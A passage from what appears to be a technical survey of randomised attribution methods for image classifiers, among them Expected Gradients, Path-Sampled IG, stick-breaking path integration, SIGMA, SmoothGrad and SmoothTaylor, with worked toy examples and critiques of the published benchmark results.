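Captum sets the noise to zero by default, which makes GradientSHAP identical to Expected Gradients. It also defaults to only five draws, which leave an error of 0.27 on an attribution of 0.83 in the two-baseline example. The SHAP library offers Expected Gradients under the name GradientExplainer. Its defaults are no noise and 200 draws, which would reduce that error to 0.04. GradientExplainer can also start from a layer inside the network. SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet* applies it to the input of an image classifier's seventh layer, with that layer's activations for other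 images as the baselines.

The "SHAP" in these names refers to Shapley values, which average over the orders in which features can be switched on. Captum's documentation describes GradientSHAP as an approximation to them that assumes features are independent and their effects add up. The small function violates the second assumption because it multiplies the pixels. Its Shapley values are $(1/2, 1/2)$ from the baseline $(0,0)$ and $(1, 0)$ from $(0,1)$, which average to $(3/4, 1/4)$. Expected Gradients converges to $(5/6, 1/6)$ instead. More draws will not remove the difference, because the two methods use different paths.

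### Which distribution to draw from

Averaging over baselines replaces the arbitrary choice of a single baseline with an arbitrary choice of distribution, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out. The article compares uniform noise, Gaussian noise around $x$ and the training data. Averaging over many noise images removes the specks that a single noise image leaves, because each image matches $x$ at different pixels.

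Gaussian noise around $x$ is risky when the noise is small, because the baselines then have almost the same output as $x$ and there is little change to explain. On the small function, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives attributions of $(-0.01, 0)$. These satisfy expected completeness, because the average output over the baselines is 1.01. But they describe the curvature of $F$ around $x$ and don't explain how the output got from 0 to 1.

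Drawing baselines from the training data avoids this problem. The article argues that supervised learning already assumes the training images represent the images the model will receive, so the same distribution can represent an unknown pixel. The map then explains the difference between the score for $x$ and the model's average score.

One experiment in the article tests attribution methods on a network for which the important pixels are known. The network is trained on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, altered so that the brightness of a patch in the top left corner encodes the digit. Its results without the patch confirm that it relies heavily on the patch. Expected Gradients with training baselines highlights the patch, while a simple edge detector outlines the digit neatly and looks more convincing to a human. For the digit 0 the patch is black, so IG with a black baseline would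 miss it.

The article's results on ordinary photographs are less clear. One test removed the pixels with the highest attributions from 1000 correctly classified images and measured how fast the score fell. Baselines from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most of the others. A single blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline may do better when it resembles the way the test removes information. Another test removed a box around the centre of mass of each attribution map. All the baselines did about equally well on it and only slightly better than a random map, perhaps because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. Each method used 500 samples, although constant baselines need fewer to converge.

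*Local path integration for attribution* (2023) argues that Expected Gradients often overstates the importance of irrelevant background. A likely reason is the factor $x_i - b_i$. A random training photograph differs from $x$ almost everywhere, including the background, so even a small gradient there produces an attribution. With a black baseline, the factor is close to zero in the dark parts of $x$, so they receive little attribution. On a ResNet-50 classifier, Murphy and Shrestha measured a slightly smaller share of positive attribution on the object for Expected Gradients than for IG.

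### Weighting baselines by fitness

Expected Gradients gives every baseline the same weight, however poor the resulting map. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, propose weights that depend on the image being explained. Their method, Weighted IG, computes a full IG map from each baseline $b_k$ and then ranks the pixels by that map. It masks pixels from the top of the ranking until the model's score has fallen to half its original value. If this takes $D_k$ pixels, the weights and the final attribution are

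$$w_k = \frac{1/D_k}{\sum_j 1/D_j}, \qquad a_i = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{IG}_i(x, b_k).$$

If one map halves the score after 1000 masked pixels and another after 4000, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A binary search finds $D_k$ without trying every number of pixels. The search assumes that the score keeps falling as the mask grows, which is not always true for a network.

The default version has little randomness. Four of its six baselines are fixed once $x$ is given: a black image, a white image, the median colour of $x$ and the average colour of its corners. The other two are random noise. A fixed rule sets the weights, whereas other methods learn how to mix the types of baseline.

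The attributions sum to $F(x) - \sum_k w_k F(b_k)$, a weighted form of expected completeness. The weights depend on both the model and $x$, so averaged IG's guarantees of linearity and continuity do not carry over.

Tran and colleagues compared their weights with equal weights on seven image classifiers. They call the equally weighted average Expected Gradients, but it uses the same six baselines and no training images, so the results show the effect of weighting and not how their method compares with the original Expected Gradients. Their weights improved both measures on every classifier. The average area under the deletion curve fell from 0.0575 to 0.0428. The overlap score, which measures how many of the highest-ranked pixels lie inside the object's outline, rose from 0.407 to 0.455.

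The weighting accounts for part of the gain on the deletion test, because it favours maps for which masking only a few pixels lowers the score, and the test measures nearly the same thing. Overlap is more independent of the weighting, though it measures agreement with human annotation. The relative gain was 12% for overlap and 27% for deletion. The experiments excluded images that the network misclassified.

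Another experiment helps separate the benefit of the weights from that of using several baselines. Tran and colleagues combined their approach with IDGI, a variant of IG that weights each step of the path by its contribution to the change in output. The deletion score was 0.0695 with one baseline, 0.0526 with six equally weighted baselines and 0.0501 with fitness weights. With IDGI, then, nearly 90% of the improvement came from the additional baselines. The fitness weights also made the method slower. With ordinary IG maps, it took 3.45 seconds per image with fitness weights and 0.60 with equal weights. Tran and colleagues do not test whether equal weights would perform as well if the extra time were used for more baselines.

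Some baselines seem to contribute nothing. When Tran and colleagues dropped those with less than a quarter of the average weight, the results improved marginally, to 0.0423 for deletion and 0.456 for overlap. This supports the idea that $D_k$ can identify a bad baseline, at least on average. They do not claim it works for every image, and they note that a baseline can get a high weight for a map that highlights features outside the object.

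### Drawing baselines on the line itself

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) draws its baselines from a much narrower set. It starts with an ordinary baseline $b$ and the straight line $\gamma(\alpha) = b + \alpha(x-b)$. It then draws a number $s$ between 0 and 1 from a density $p$ and uses the point $b_s = \gamma(s)$ as the baseline. If $b$ is a black image, $b_s$ is a dimmed copy of $x$.

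This choice reduces the whole average to a single integral. The line from $b_s$ to $x$ is the last part of the original line, so IG from $b_s$ adds up the same gradients but starts at $s$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, b_s) = (x_i - b_i)\int_s^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

The gradient at position $\alpha$ counts only if the path starts before it, that is, if $s \le \alpha$. The probability of this is $G(\alpha) = \int_0^\alpha p(s)\,ds$, the cumulative distribution function of $s$. Averaging over $s$ therefore gives

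$$\mathrm{PSIG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

If $s$ is uniform, $G(\alpha) = \alpha$, so a gradient halfway along the line counts half and a gradient at $x$ counts fully. For the small function with $b = (0,0)$,

$$\mathrm{PSIG}_1 = \int_0^1 \alpha \cdot 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{PSIG}_2 = \int_0^1 \alpha \cdot \alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

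The sum is $3/4 = 1 - 1/4$, which is what expected completeness requires. The random grey baselines gave the same attributions, because plain grey images lie on the line from black to white.

Path-Sampled IG therefore doesn't need random draws. Software can evaluate the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line, multiply by $G$ and add up the results, using the same amount of compute as plain IG. For the grey baselines, a weighted sum over the midpoints of twelve steps has an error of 0.0017 on the first attribution, compared with 0.0019 for ten thousand random draws with 50 gradients each.

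Kamalov and colleagues state that the error shrinks like $m^{-1/2}$ with $m$ random baselines. With $m$ evenly spaced points on a smooth function, it shrinks like $m^{-1}$, so halving the error takes only twice as many points. They confirm the advantage of even spacing on a sigmoid function of three variables. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps where a unit switches on or off, but the $m^{-1}$ rate still holds if the line crosses finitely many of these boundaries and the jumps are finite. However, the error can be large when the gradient fluctuates a lot along the line.

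*Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* (Kamalov, Al Falasi and Thabtah, 2025) is an earlier paper that also weights the integral. It allows any non-negative weight $g(\alpha)$ and uses $g(\alpha) = e^\alpha$ on brain scans. With this weight, the attributions no longer sum to the change in output. On the small function they are about $(1.44, 0.72)$, which sums to 2.15, while the output rises by 1. Dividing the weight by $e$ turns it into a cumulative distribution that picks the original baseline with probability $1/e$, about 37%, and otherwise a point further along the line. So, apart from the scale, the exponential map is also an average over baselines on the line. The paper supports the method with example maps that highlight plausible brain regions. It describes the maps as sharp and stable but measures neither property and shows no plain IG maps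 for comparison.

When baselines are sampled on the line between $x$ and $b$, a pixel that is black in both is also black in every $b_s$, so it still receives zero attribution.

### Whether lower variance means a better map

Kamalov and colleagues also claim that Path-Sampled IG makes attributions more stable. They model the gradient along the line as a smooth signal plus noise that is independent from point to point and equally strong everywhere. A weight $G$ then multiplies the variance of the attribution by $\int_0^1 G(\alpha)^2\,d\alpha$. With uniform sampling this is $\int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = 1/3$. They checked the result by adding artificial noise to the gradients of three functions, with 1000 trials each:

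| Function | Variance, IG | Variance, Path-Sampled IG | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.00992 | 0.00333 | 0.336 |
| Quadratic | 0.01003 | 0.00335 | 0.334 |
| Sigmoid | 0.00982 | 0.00333 | 0.339 |

The three rows are nearly identical because the variance depends only on the noise and the weights, not on the functions, and the noise is the same in each row. The experiment confirms the integral of $\alpha^2$ but provides no evidence about real networks.

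The comparison also does not account for the size of the attributions. Halving every IG attribution would reduce the variance to a quarter without making the map more reliable. The relevant measure is the signal divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Kamalov and colleagues do not compute this ratio, so the calculation here is not from their paper.

Suppose the true gradient is constant along the line. The weight $\alpha$ averages 1/2, so the attribution falls to half its IG value, while the standard deviation falls to $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.577, of its IG value. The signal-to-noise ratio is then $0.5/0.577 \approx 0.87$ times its IG value, so the weighting makes the map less reliable in this case.

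The general case depends on where along the line the attribution builds up. Let $\mu(\alpha)$ be the true gradient for one pixel, and let

$$m = \frac{\int_0^1 \alpha\,\mu(\alpha)\,d\alpha}{\int_0^1 \mu(\alpha)\,d\alpha}$$

be the average position at which its attribution accumulates. The weighting multiplies the signal by $m$ and the standard deviation by $1/\sqrt{3}$, so it multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt{3}\,m$. It helps when $m$ exceeds 0.577. On the small function the gradients grow like $\alpha^2$, which gives $m = 0.75$ and an improvement of 30%. In the saturated example, $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, the output rises only on the first half of the line. There $m = 0.25$, and the ratio falls to 0.43 of its IG value.

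Image classifiers probably resemble the saturated example, since Inception V4's score rises early. The weight $\alpha$ suppresses the part of the line where the score rises and keeps the flat part, where Kapishnikov and colleagues found that stray gradients can remain large.

The weighting could still help if the noise were strongest near the baseline. With a constant true gradient and noise only on the first half of the line, the weighting halves the signal but cuts the noise variance to 1/12, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises by 73%. There is some reason to distrust that part of the path, since the images there are faint and unlike the training data, and Murphy and Shrestha object that IG gives it the same weight as the input. The benefit also depends on the correlation between neighbouring gradients. In the extreme case where the noise is constant along the line, the weighting halves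 both the noise and a constant signal, so their ratio stays the same.

A user can roughly judge whether the weighting helps from the model's score along the line, without computing gradients. If we rescale the score to run from 0 at $b$ to 1 at $x$, the average position at which it rises is 1 minus its average value along the line. Under the equal-noise model, the weighting therefore improves the ratio for the total attribution only if the rescaled score averages less than 0.42. A score that rises sharply near the baseline and then stays flat averages far more than 0.42.

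## Sampling the route and adding noise

Even with the baseline and the explained input fixed, a method can choose the route between them at random, and the distribution over routes affects the attribution. For the function $F(x_1,x_2) = x_1^2x_2$, raising $x_1$ first gave the attribution $(0,1)$ and raising $x_2$ first gave $(1,0)$. If a coin flip decides the order, the average is $(1/2, 1/2)$, while IG's straight line gives $(2/3, 1/3)$.

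### One pixel at a time

The coin-flip average is the Shapley value of the small function, because the Shapley value averages a feature's contribution equally over all $d!$ orders of switching on $d$ features.

If a path switches features on one at a time, attributions can be computed without gradients. The integral over each switch equals the change in the model's output, so it is enough to run the model before and after the switch. But a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so a single random order takes about 50,000 runs of the model, and an average needs many orders.

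The Shapley value and IG give different attributions because they handle interactions differently. For $F = x_1^p x_2^q$ with the same end points, IG divides the output in the ratio $p : q$. The Shapley value divides it equally whatever the powers are, because the output stays at zero until both pixels are on, and whichever moves last gets all of it. This is a reason to prefer the Shapley value for studying what happens when whole pixels go missing, while IG suits questions about fading all the pixels in together.

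### Stick-breaking routes

Jeon, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Beyond Single Path Integrated Gradients for Reliable Input Attribution*, sample paths that lie between these two extremes. They note that a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its input space splits into regions within which the gradient is constant. A feature's attribution combines the gradients of the regions that the path crosses, weighted by how far the feature moves in each. One path crosses only a few of a very large number of regions, and another path between the same end points may cross quite different ones. Their method, Stick-breaking Path Integration (SPI), therefore averages over many paths.

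The procedure for drawing a route treats each pixel separately:

1. Take a stick of length 1, which stands for the pixel's whole distance from its baseline value to its final value.
2. Break off a random fraction $\beta_1$ of the stick, then a fraction $\beta_2$ of what remains, and so on. Each fraction comes from a Beta$(1, c)$ distribution, whose mean is $1/(1+c)$.
3. Give each piece a time, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
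4. At that time, move the pixel by that piece's share of the distance.

The $k$-th piece has length $\beta_k\prod_{j<k}(1-\beta_j)$. When the concentration $c$ is large, the pieces are tiny and every pixel moves at a nearly constant speed, which reproduces IG's straight line. When $c$ is close to zero, the first piece is almost the whole stick. Each pixel then jumps once, at a random time, so the pixels change one by one in random order and the average approaches the Shapley value. Jeon and colleagues point out the first limit but not the second, which follows from the construction.

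The small function shows how the answer slides from one to the other. At time $t$, the fraction of its distance that a pixel has covered has mean $t$ and variance $t(1-t)/(c+1)$. The second pixel moves independently of the first and at unit speed on average, so its expected attribution is

$$\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\big[x_1(t)^2\big]\,dt = \int_0^1\Big(t^2 + \frac{t(1-t)}{c+1}\Big)dt = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{6(c+1)} .$$

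This is 1/2 at $c = 0$ and falls to 1/3 as $c$ grows. At $c = 10$, the setting that did best in the insertion and deletion tests, the attribution is $(0.652, 0.348)$, which is very close to IG's.

No pixel reverses direction along a path, and the random draws do not depend on the model. SPI is therefore a mixture of monotone paths and has the properties of such mixtures, including completeness. Like IG, it gives zero attribution to pixels that already have their baseline value.

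Jeon and colleagues ran the insertion and deletion tests on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The table shows the areas under the curve for SPI and three of the five methods they compared it with. FullGrad is a gradient method that also accounts for the network's bias terms.

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, Inception-v3 | Insertion, ResNet-18 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, Inception-v3 | Deletion, ResNet-18 |
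|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.096 | 0.243 | 0.158 | 0.036 | 0.066 | 0.038 |
| Guided IG | 0.110 | 0.255 | 0.185 | 0.029 | 0.061 | 0.020 |
| FullGrad | 0.415 | 0.558 | 0.448 | 0.110 | 0.175 | 0.131 |
| SPI | 0.443 | 0.704 | 0.515 | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.018 |

SPI has the best score in every column, and its insertion scores are about three to four and a half times those of IG. This gain is surprisingly large for a method whose routes stay fairly close to the straight line. Its source is unclear from this comparison because none of the other methods averages over random draws. Expected Gradients or IG with noise added to the input might have gained as much.

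A further experiment used ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which replaces the highest-ranked pixels of every training image with the image's average colour, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the maps are good, accuracy should fall fast. Retraining addresses the concern that a network may fail on altered images merely because it wasn't trained on any. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, removing 10% of the pixels left a ResNet-18 with 31.0% accuracy when SPI chose the pixels, 38.9% with Guided IG and 39.7% with IG. With 90% removed, accuracy with SPI was 10.9%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Jeon and colleagues write that they measured accuracy on the standard test set. If they left those images unaltered, the new networks were trained on altered images but tested on unaltered ones, and some of the fall in accuracy reflects that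 mismatch.

A variant called SPI-P also uses the spread of each pixel's attributions across routes. It treats them as draws from a normal distribution and reports the probability that a pixel's attribution exceeds a threshold, set at the top 5% of the averaged map. If a pixel's average is below the threshold, this probability rises as the routes disagree more. With a mean of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6, the probability is practically zero for a standard deviation of 0.02 and 31% for a standard deviation of 0.2. This may be why SPI-P highlighted background at low concentrations. The normal assumption is also weakest at low concentrations. On the small function with $c$ near zero, every route gives a pixel either 0 or 1.

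Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, object to any route that moves pixels separately. Natural images lie on a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible images. Their neighbouring pixels vary together, so a move that stays on the surface has to change many pixels jointly. A step that changes only a few pixels moves off the surface's tangent by an amount proportional to the step's length. The surface itself curves away from the tangent only by an amount proportional to the square of that length, so a small enough step leaves the surface. Kim and colleagues direct this objection at Guided IG, but it also applies to random routes. Suppose that only plain grey images, whose two pixels are equal, are natural in the two-pixel world. The straight line from black to white passes only through such images. Halfway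 along an SPI route with $c = 10$, the two pixels typically differ by 0.21, and a one-at-a-time route passes through an image with one white pixel and one black one.

Their remedy is to plan the path, without randomness, inside the compressed code of an image autoencoder, where changing one number alters many pixels in a coordinated way. Other methods use a diffusion model to build the path.

### SIGMA's random descent

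SIGMA, the Self-guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution, has no baseline. Henry, Ruget and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, start at the explained input and walk downhill until the classifier no longer recognises it. At each step the current image is $z$, and the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw a pattern $\Delta$ that is $+1$ or $-1$ at each pixel with equal probability.
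2. Run the model on $z + h\Delta$ and on $z - h\Delta$, where $h$ is a small constant.
3. Move $z$ against the estimated gradient $\dfrac{F(z+h\Delta) - F(z-h\Delta)}{2h}\,\Delta$, multiplied by a step size.
4. Compute the true gradient at the new image, rescale it so that its entries sum to the drop in confidence during this step, and add it to the map.

The walk ends when confidence in the original class falls below 1%. For small $h$, the estimate in step 3 is close to $(\nabla F\cdot\Delta)\,\Delta$. Its average over patterns is the true gradient, because $\Delta_i\Delta_j$ averages to zero for two different pixels. A single step is much cruder, because it moves every pixel by the same amount, some up and some down, and only picks the better of two opposite directions.

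A single run follows one route, without averaging. Because the route differs from run to run, Henry and colleagues average their published results over a small sample of seven runs. The end points also differ. Seven routes from a picture of a goldfish ended at images that the network classified variously as a loggerhead turtle, a tiger shark and a hammerhead. To a person, these images still look like noisy versions of the original. They are in effect adversarial images, which Sundararajan and colleagues warned against using as baselines.

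SIGMA's attributions sum to the confidence lost along the route because of the rescaling in step 4. A path integral multiplies each pixel's gradient by that pixel's own movement, whereas SIGMA multiplies all the gradients by one common factor. Consider the small function at $(1,1)$, where the gradient is $(2,1)$, and a step that lowers $x_1$ by a small $\delta$ and raises $x_2$ by $\delta$. The output drops by $2\delta - \delta = \delta$. The path integral assigns $2\delta$ of the drop to $x_1$ and $-\delta$ to $x_2$. SIGMA assigns them $2\delta/3$ and $\delta/3$, so $x_2$ gets a positive share of the drop even though raising it increased the output.

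The common factor can also cause problems when a gradient map contains both signs. Suppose two pixels have gradients 4.9 and $-5.0$, and the confidence drops by 0.1. Rescaling the gradients so that their sum changes from $-0.1$ to $0.1$ gives $-4.9$ and $5.0$. Both signs flip, and both values are about fifty times as large in magnitude as the drop they are supposed to account for.

According to the supplement to *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (2026), SIGMA treats interchangeable pixels alike if they receive identical perturbations at every iteration. If an independent coin flip decides each pixel's perturbation, the chance that two pixels match at all twenty steps is about one in a million. Averaging over many runs reduces the difference between their attributions, because each run is as likely as the same run with the two pixels swapped, so the attributions are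 equal on average.

SIGMA weights each step by the drop in confidence so that saturated steps, which leave the score unchanged, add nothing to the map. Henry and colleagues test the idea with the softmax information curve, which plots the model's confidence as pixels are revealed in order of attribution. On one image, the area under the curve was 0.92 for gradients from the part of the route where the confidence changes quickly, 0.69 for those from the flat part, and 0.42 for a random order. The flat part thus contains some information, though less.

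On 1000 ImageNet images, SIGMA had a slightly larger area than IG on three convolutional networks (0.60 against 0.53, 0.60 against 0.56 and 0.56 against 0.55) and a slightly smaller one on a vision transformer (0.75 against 0.76). In annotated X-ray scans of baggage, the highest point of the map fell on the prohibited item 58% of the time for SIGMA and 23% for IG. In annotated CT scans of lung nodules, it fell on the nodule 58% of the time for SIGMA and 94% for IG. IG used a single black baseline throughout, so these figures do not separate the effect of the random walk from the effect of averaging seven maps.

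The running times reported in the supplement are hard to reconcile. Its text gives 27 seconds for seven SIGMA runs and 42 seconds for IG with 200 steps, but its table of average times on ImageNet gives 39.75 seconds for a single SIGMA run and 5.25 seconds for IG. IG's running time should hardly vary between images of the same size, so a different choice of image does not explain the gap.

### Averaging gradients over noisy copies

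Halfway along an SPI route with $c = 10$, each pixel has covered about half its distance, with a standard deviation of 0.15, independently of its neighbours. The image is then the photograph at about half brightness with noise added. Route sampling therefore partly averages gradients over noisy images, which SmoothGrad does directly, without a path.

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the explained input, computes the gradient, and averages over many draws. The result has a simple interpretation. Let

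$$F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

be a smoothed model whose output at $x$ is the average output over noisy copies of $x$. If the gradient is bounded, one can exchange the derivative and the average:

$$\nabla F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

SmoothGrad therefore estimates the exact gradient of a slightly different model. For the small function, that model is $F_\sigma(x) = (x_1^2 + \sigma^2)\,x_2$, and its gradient at $(1,1)$ is $(2,\ 1+\sigma^2)$. Without noise this is the plain gradient $(2,1)$, and at $\sigma = 1$ both pixels score 2. The entries sum to $3 + \sigma^2$, but the original function's output at $(1,1)$ is 1, so SmoothGrad, like the plain gradient, is not complete.

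SmoothGrad helps with saturation only when the noise is strong enough. The function $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has slope 1 below $x = 1$ and 0 above. At $x = 2$, SmoothGrad's average slope is therefore the probability that a noisy copy of the input lands below 1, which is 0.16 for $\sigma = 1$ but only 0.0004 for $\sigma = 0.3$.

One can apply the same procedure to other attribution methods by averaging their maps over noisy copies of $x$. Murphy and Shrestha instead smooth the model's output along an entire path.

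### SmoothTaylor, between SmoothGrad and IG

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, connect SmoothGrad with IG through Taylor's theorem. Near a point $z$, called a root, the output at $x$ is approximately

$$F(x) \approx F(z) + \sum_i (x_i - z_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(z).$$

Each term of the sum is a candidate attribution. Since it is unclear which root to use, SmoothTaylor averages over many:

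$$\mathrm{ST}_i = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[(x_i - z_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(z)\Big].$$

This is the Expected Gradients formula with the gradient always taken at the baseline. What it measures depends on where the roots are.

Suppose SmoothTaylor's sample points lie on IG's path, at $z = b + \alpha(x-b)$ with $\alpha$ uniform. Then $x_i - z_i = (1-\alpha)(x_i - b_i)$, and SmoothTaylor becomes IG with the weight $1-\alpha$ inside the integral. Path-Sampled IG with uniform sampling has the weight $\alpha$, so the two methods' attributions add up to IG's. On the small function, SmoothTaylor gives $(1/6, 1/12)$ and Path-Sampled IG gives $(1/2, 1/4)$, which add up to IG's $(2/3, 1/3)$. Kamalov and colleagues show that Path-Sampled IG's attributions fall short of the full total $F(x) - F(b)$ by the average output along the line minus $F(b)$. SmoothTaylor's attributions sum to exactly this shortfall.

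Goh and colleagues use different roots in practice. They take $z = x + \varepsilon$, the same noisy copies as in SmoothGrad, so that the method needs no baseline. Up to sign, each draw is then the SmoothGrad gradient multiplied by the noise that produced it. Integration by parts gives the average:

$$\mathrm{ST}_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x+\varepsilon)\Big] = -\,\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial^2 F_\sigma}{\partial x_i^2}(x).$$

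The attributions now depend on the curvature of the smoothed model and not on its slope. On the small function they are $(-2\sigma^2, 0)$, so the second pixel gets zero even though the output is proportional to it. In a linear model every pixel gets zero.

Goh and colleagues argue that SmoothTaylor loosely satisfies completeness, because the roots are so close to $x$ that the output barely changes and the attributions should sum to nearly zero. This is a weak guarantee, and for small noise the sum is also about twice what expected completeness requires. On the small function, the sum is $-2\sigma^2$, while $F(x)$ minus the average output at the roots is $-\sigma^2$.

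Even so, SmoothTaylor did well in tests on 1000 ImageNet pictures. One measure is the area under the score curve as random noise replaces the most highlighted patches of the image. The other is the roughness of the map, which adds up differences between neighbouring pixels at several scales. Lower is better for both. These are the results for DenseNet121, an image classifier:

| Method | Gradients per image | Area under the score curve | Roughness |
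|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 50 | 23.63 | 1.52 |
| IG, one noise baseline | 50 | 21.51 | 1.62 |
| IG, average of 20 noise baselines | 1000 | 21.43 | 1.39 |
| SmoothTaylor, $\sigma = 0.5$, 100 roots | 100 | 21.25 | 1.23 |
| SmoothTaylor, $\sigma = 0.5$, 200 roots | 200 | 21.13 | 1.16 |

Replacing the black baseline with a single noise image accounts for most of the improvement in the score curve, perhaps because the test itself removes information by inserting noise. SmoothTaylor does slightly better than the single noise baseline and uses far fewer gradients than averaging over 20 baselines. Its maps are also smoother, by a clearer margin, but a smooth map isn't necessarily faithful.

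Monte Carlo error may partly explain why a measure of curvature picks out important patches. In a linear model with coefficients $w_i$, which has no curvature, the average over 150 roots with $\sigma = 0.5$ still varies randomly around zero with standard deviation $0.04\,|w_i|$. Goh and colleagues display and rank absolute values, so this error would look like a grainy map of how strongly the model depends on each pixel. A ReLU network also has real curvature where its linear pieces meet, and their experiments do not separate its effect from that of the sampling error.

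The result depends heavily on the amount of noise. With 100 roots, the area under the score curve was 23.45 at $\sigma = 0.0001$, 21.24 at 0.3 and 23.54 at 2. Goh and colleagues attribute the poor result at the lowest noise level to the network's linear regions. If all the noisy copies stay in the region that contains $x$, they have the same gradient, so averaging has no effect. The regions differ in size from one input to another, so no single $\sigma$ suits every image.

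They therefore search for the best $\sigma$ for each image. Searching for the lowest score curve reduced its area to 19.55, but this is weak evidence because the search used the same measure as the test. The search for the smoothest map is more informative because it shows that, beyond some point, smoothing removed information about what the network uses. It reduced roughness to 0.99 but raised the area under the score curve to 22.14, which is worse than both SmoothTaylor with a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 and IG with one noise baseline.

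*Local path integration for attribution* draws baselines from a distribution around the explained input and integrates the gradient along the paths they define.

### Do noisy copies still count as images?

SmoothGrad explains the smoothed model exactly, but that model's output depends on how the network handles noisy images. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025), in *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, argue that noisy images are the wrong ones to use. They altered an image in several ways, making 1000 copies with each method, then passed the copies through a ResNet-50 and plotted the activations of its second-to-last layer in two dimensions. Dimmed copies, like those on IG's path from black, stayed close to the natural image, as did copies in which random pixels had been turned black. Copies with Gaussian noise did not align well with it.

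They also fine-tuned the network on pictures with random noise and random brightness changes, after which the SmoothGrad and IG maps became visibly worse. They attribute this to the network having learned to ignore the alterations that both methods rely on. But fine-tuning changes the network, so its maps should change too, and a few example pictures cannot show whether the new maps are wrong or only look worse.

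Luo and colleagues also claim that extra information can saturate a network, but their evidence is indirect. They blacked out more and more pixels at random and found that the size of the gradient grew at first, peaked when 60% to 80% of the pixels were gone, and then shrank. This shows that removing pixels can make a network more responsive, but they did not make the corresponding measurement for added noise.

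As an alternative to SmoothGrad, Luo and colleagues average absolute gradients over copies with randomly blacked-out pixels. They score each method by the mutual information between the map and the image, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Their method came first on all eight networks they tried, with 1.8 to 5.7 times IG's score, and SmoothGrad came second on all eight, with 1.6 to 3.0 times. If resemblance to natural images were the deciding factor, IG's dimmed copies should have beaten the noisy ones. Luo and colleagues attribute IG's weakness to a lack of variety among its samples, thereby conceding that variety can matter more than resemblance. The measure itself is questionable, because a map that copied the photograph would have the highest possible mutual information with it and reveal nothing about the network.

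A route that starts from a black baseline and restores pixels one at a time in random order passes through images like the blacked-out ones of Luo and colleagues, with 70% of the pixels still black 30% of the way along. Kim and colleagues argue from geometry that changing pixels separately takes the route away from natural images, yet in the plot by Luo and colleagues these images stay close to the original. The argument concerns pixel space and the plot shows the network's activations, so an image that looks strange to a person may still produce activations similar to the original's.

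### Noise that comes from training

Averaging over noisy inputs reduces how much a trained network's attributions fluctuate between nearby inputs, but it doesn't remove effects peculiar to that network. Suppose again that the only natural two-pixel images are plain grey, so both pixels are always equal. The models $F_A = x_1$ and $F_B = x_2$ then agree on every natural image, and training could produce either. SmoothGrad gives $(1,0)$ for the first and $(0,1)$ for the second, regardless of the noise level or the number of noisy copies.

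Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured the size of this effect in practice. They trained 30 networks of the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training batches. Then they computed each network's map for the same image. Their signal-to-noise ratio is $\|\mu\|/\|s\|$, where $\mu$ is the average map and $s$ is the map of pixelwise standard deviations. For the pair $F_A$ and $F_B$, both $\mu$ and $s$ are $(1/2, 1/2)$, so the ratio is 1.

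On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the ratio for a ResNet-18 was 0.59 with plain gradients, 0.70 with IG, and 0.68 with SmoothGrad applied on top of IG. For the deeper ResNet-101, the figures were 0.44, 0.58 and 0.47. Neither IG nor SmoothGrad reached 1 on any of the three architectures and two datasets, so the differences between equally good networks were always larger than what the networks had in common. The SmoothGrad figures come from only 50 images per dataset, too few to rank it against IG, but they do show that it doesn't remove the problem. Only Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internal feature maps and gives a much coarser picture, exceeded 1.

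As with baselines and routes, adding noisy copies reduces only the variance within one network, while averaging over networks also reduces the variance between them. Woerl and colleagues calculate that averaging over 30 networks raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 5.5, and over 50 networks by a factor of 7, which would bring the ratio well above 1 for every method they tested. This requires training dozens of networks for one explanation.

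In one comparison, fixing the starting weights so that only the batch order was random raised the ratio for plain gradients from 0.69 to 0.83, so both the starting weights and the batch order contribute. In smaller experiments, the ratio rose with network width and fell with depth and nonlinearity.

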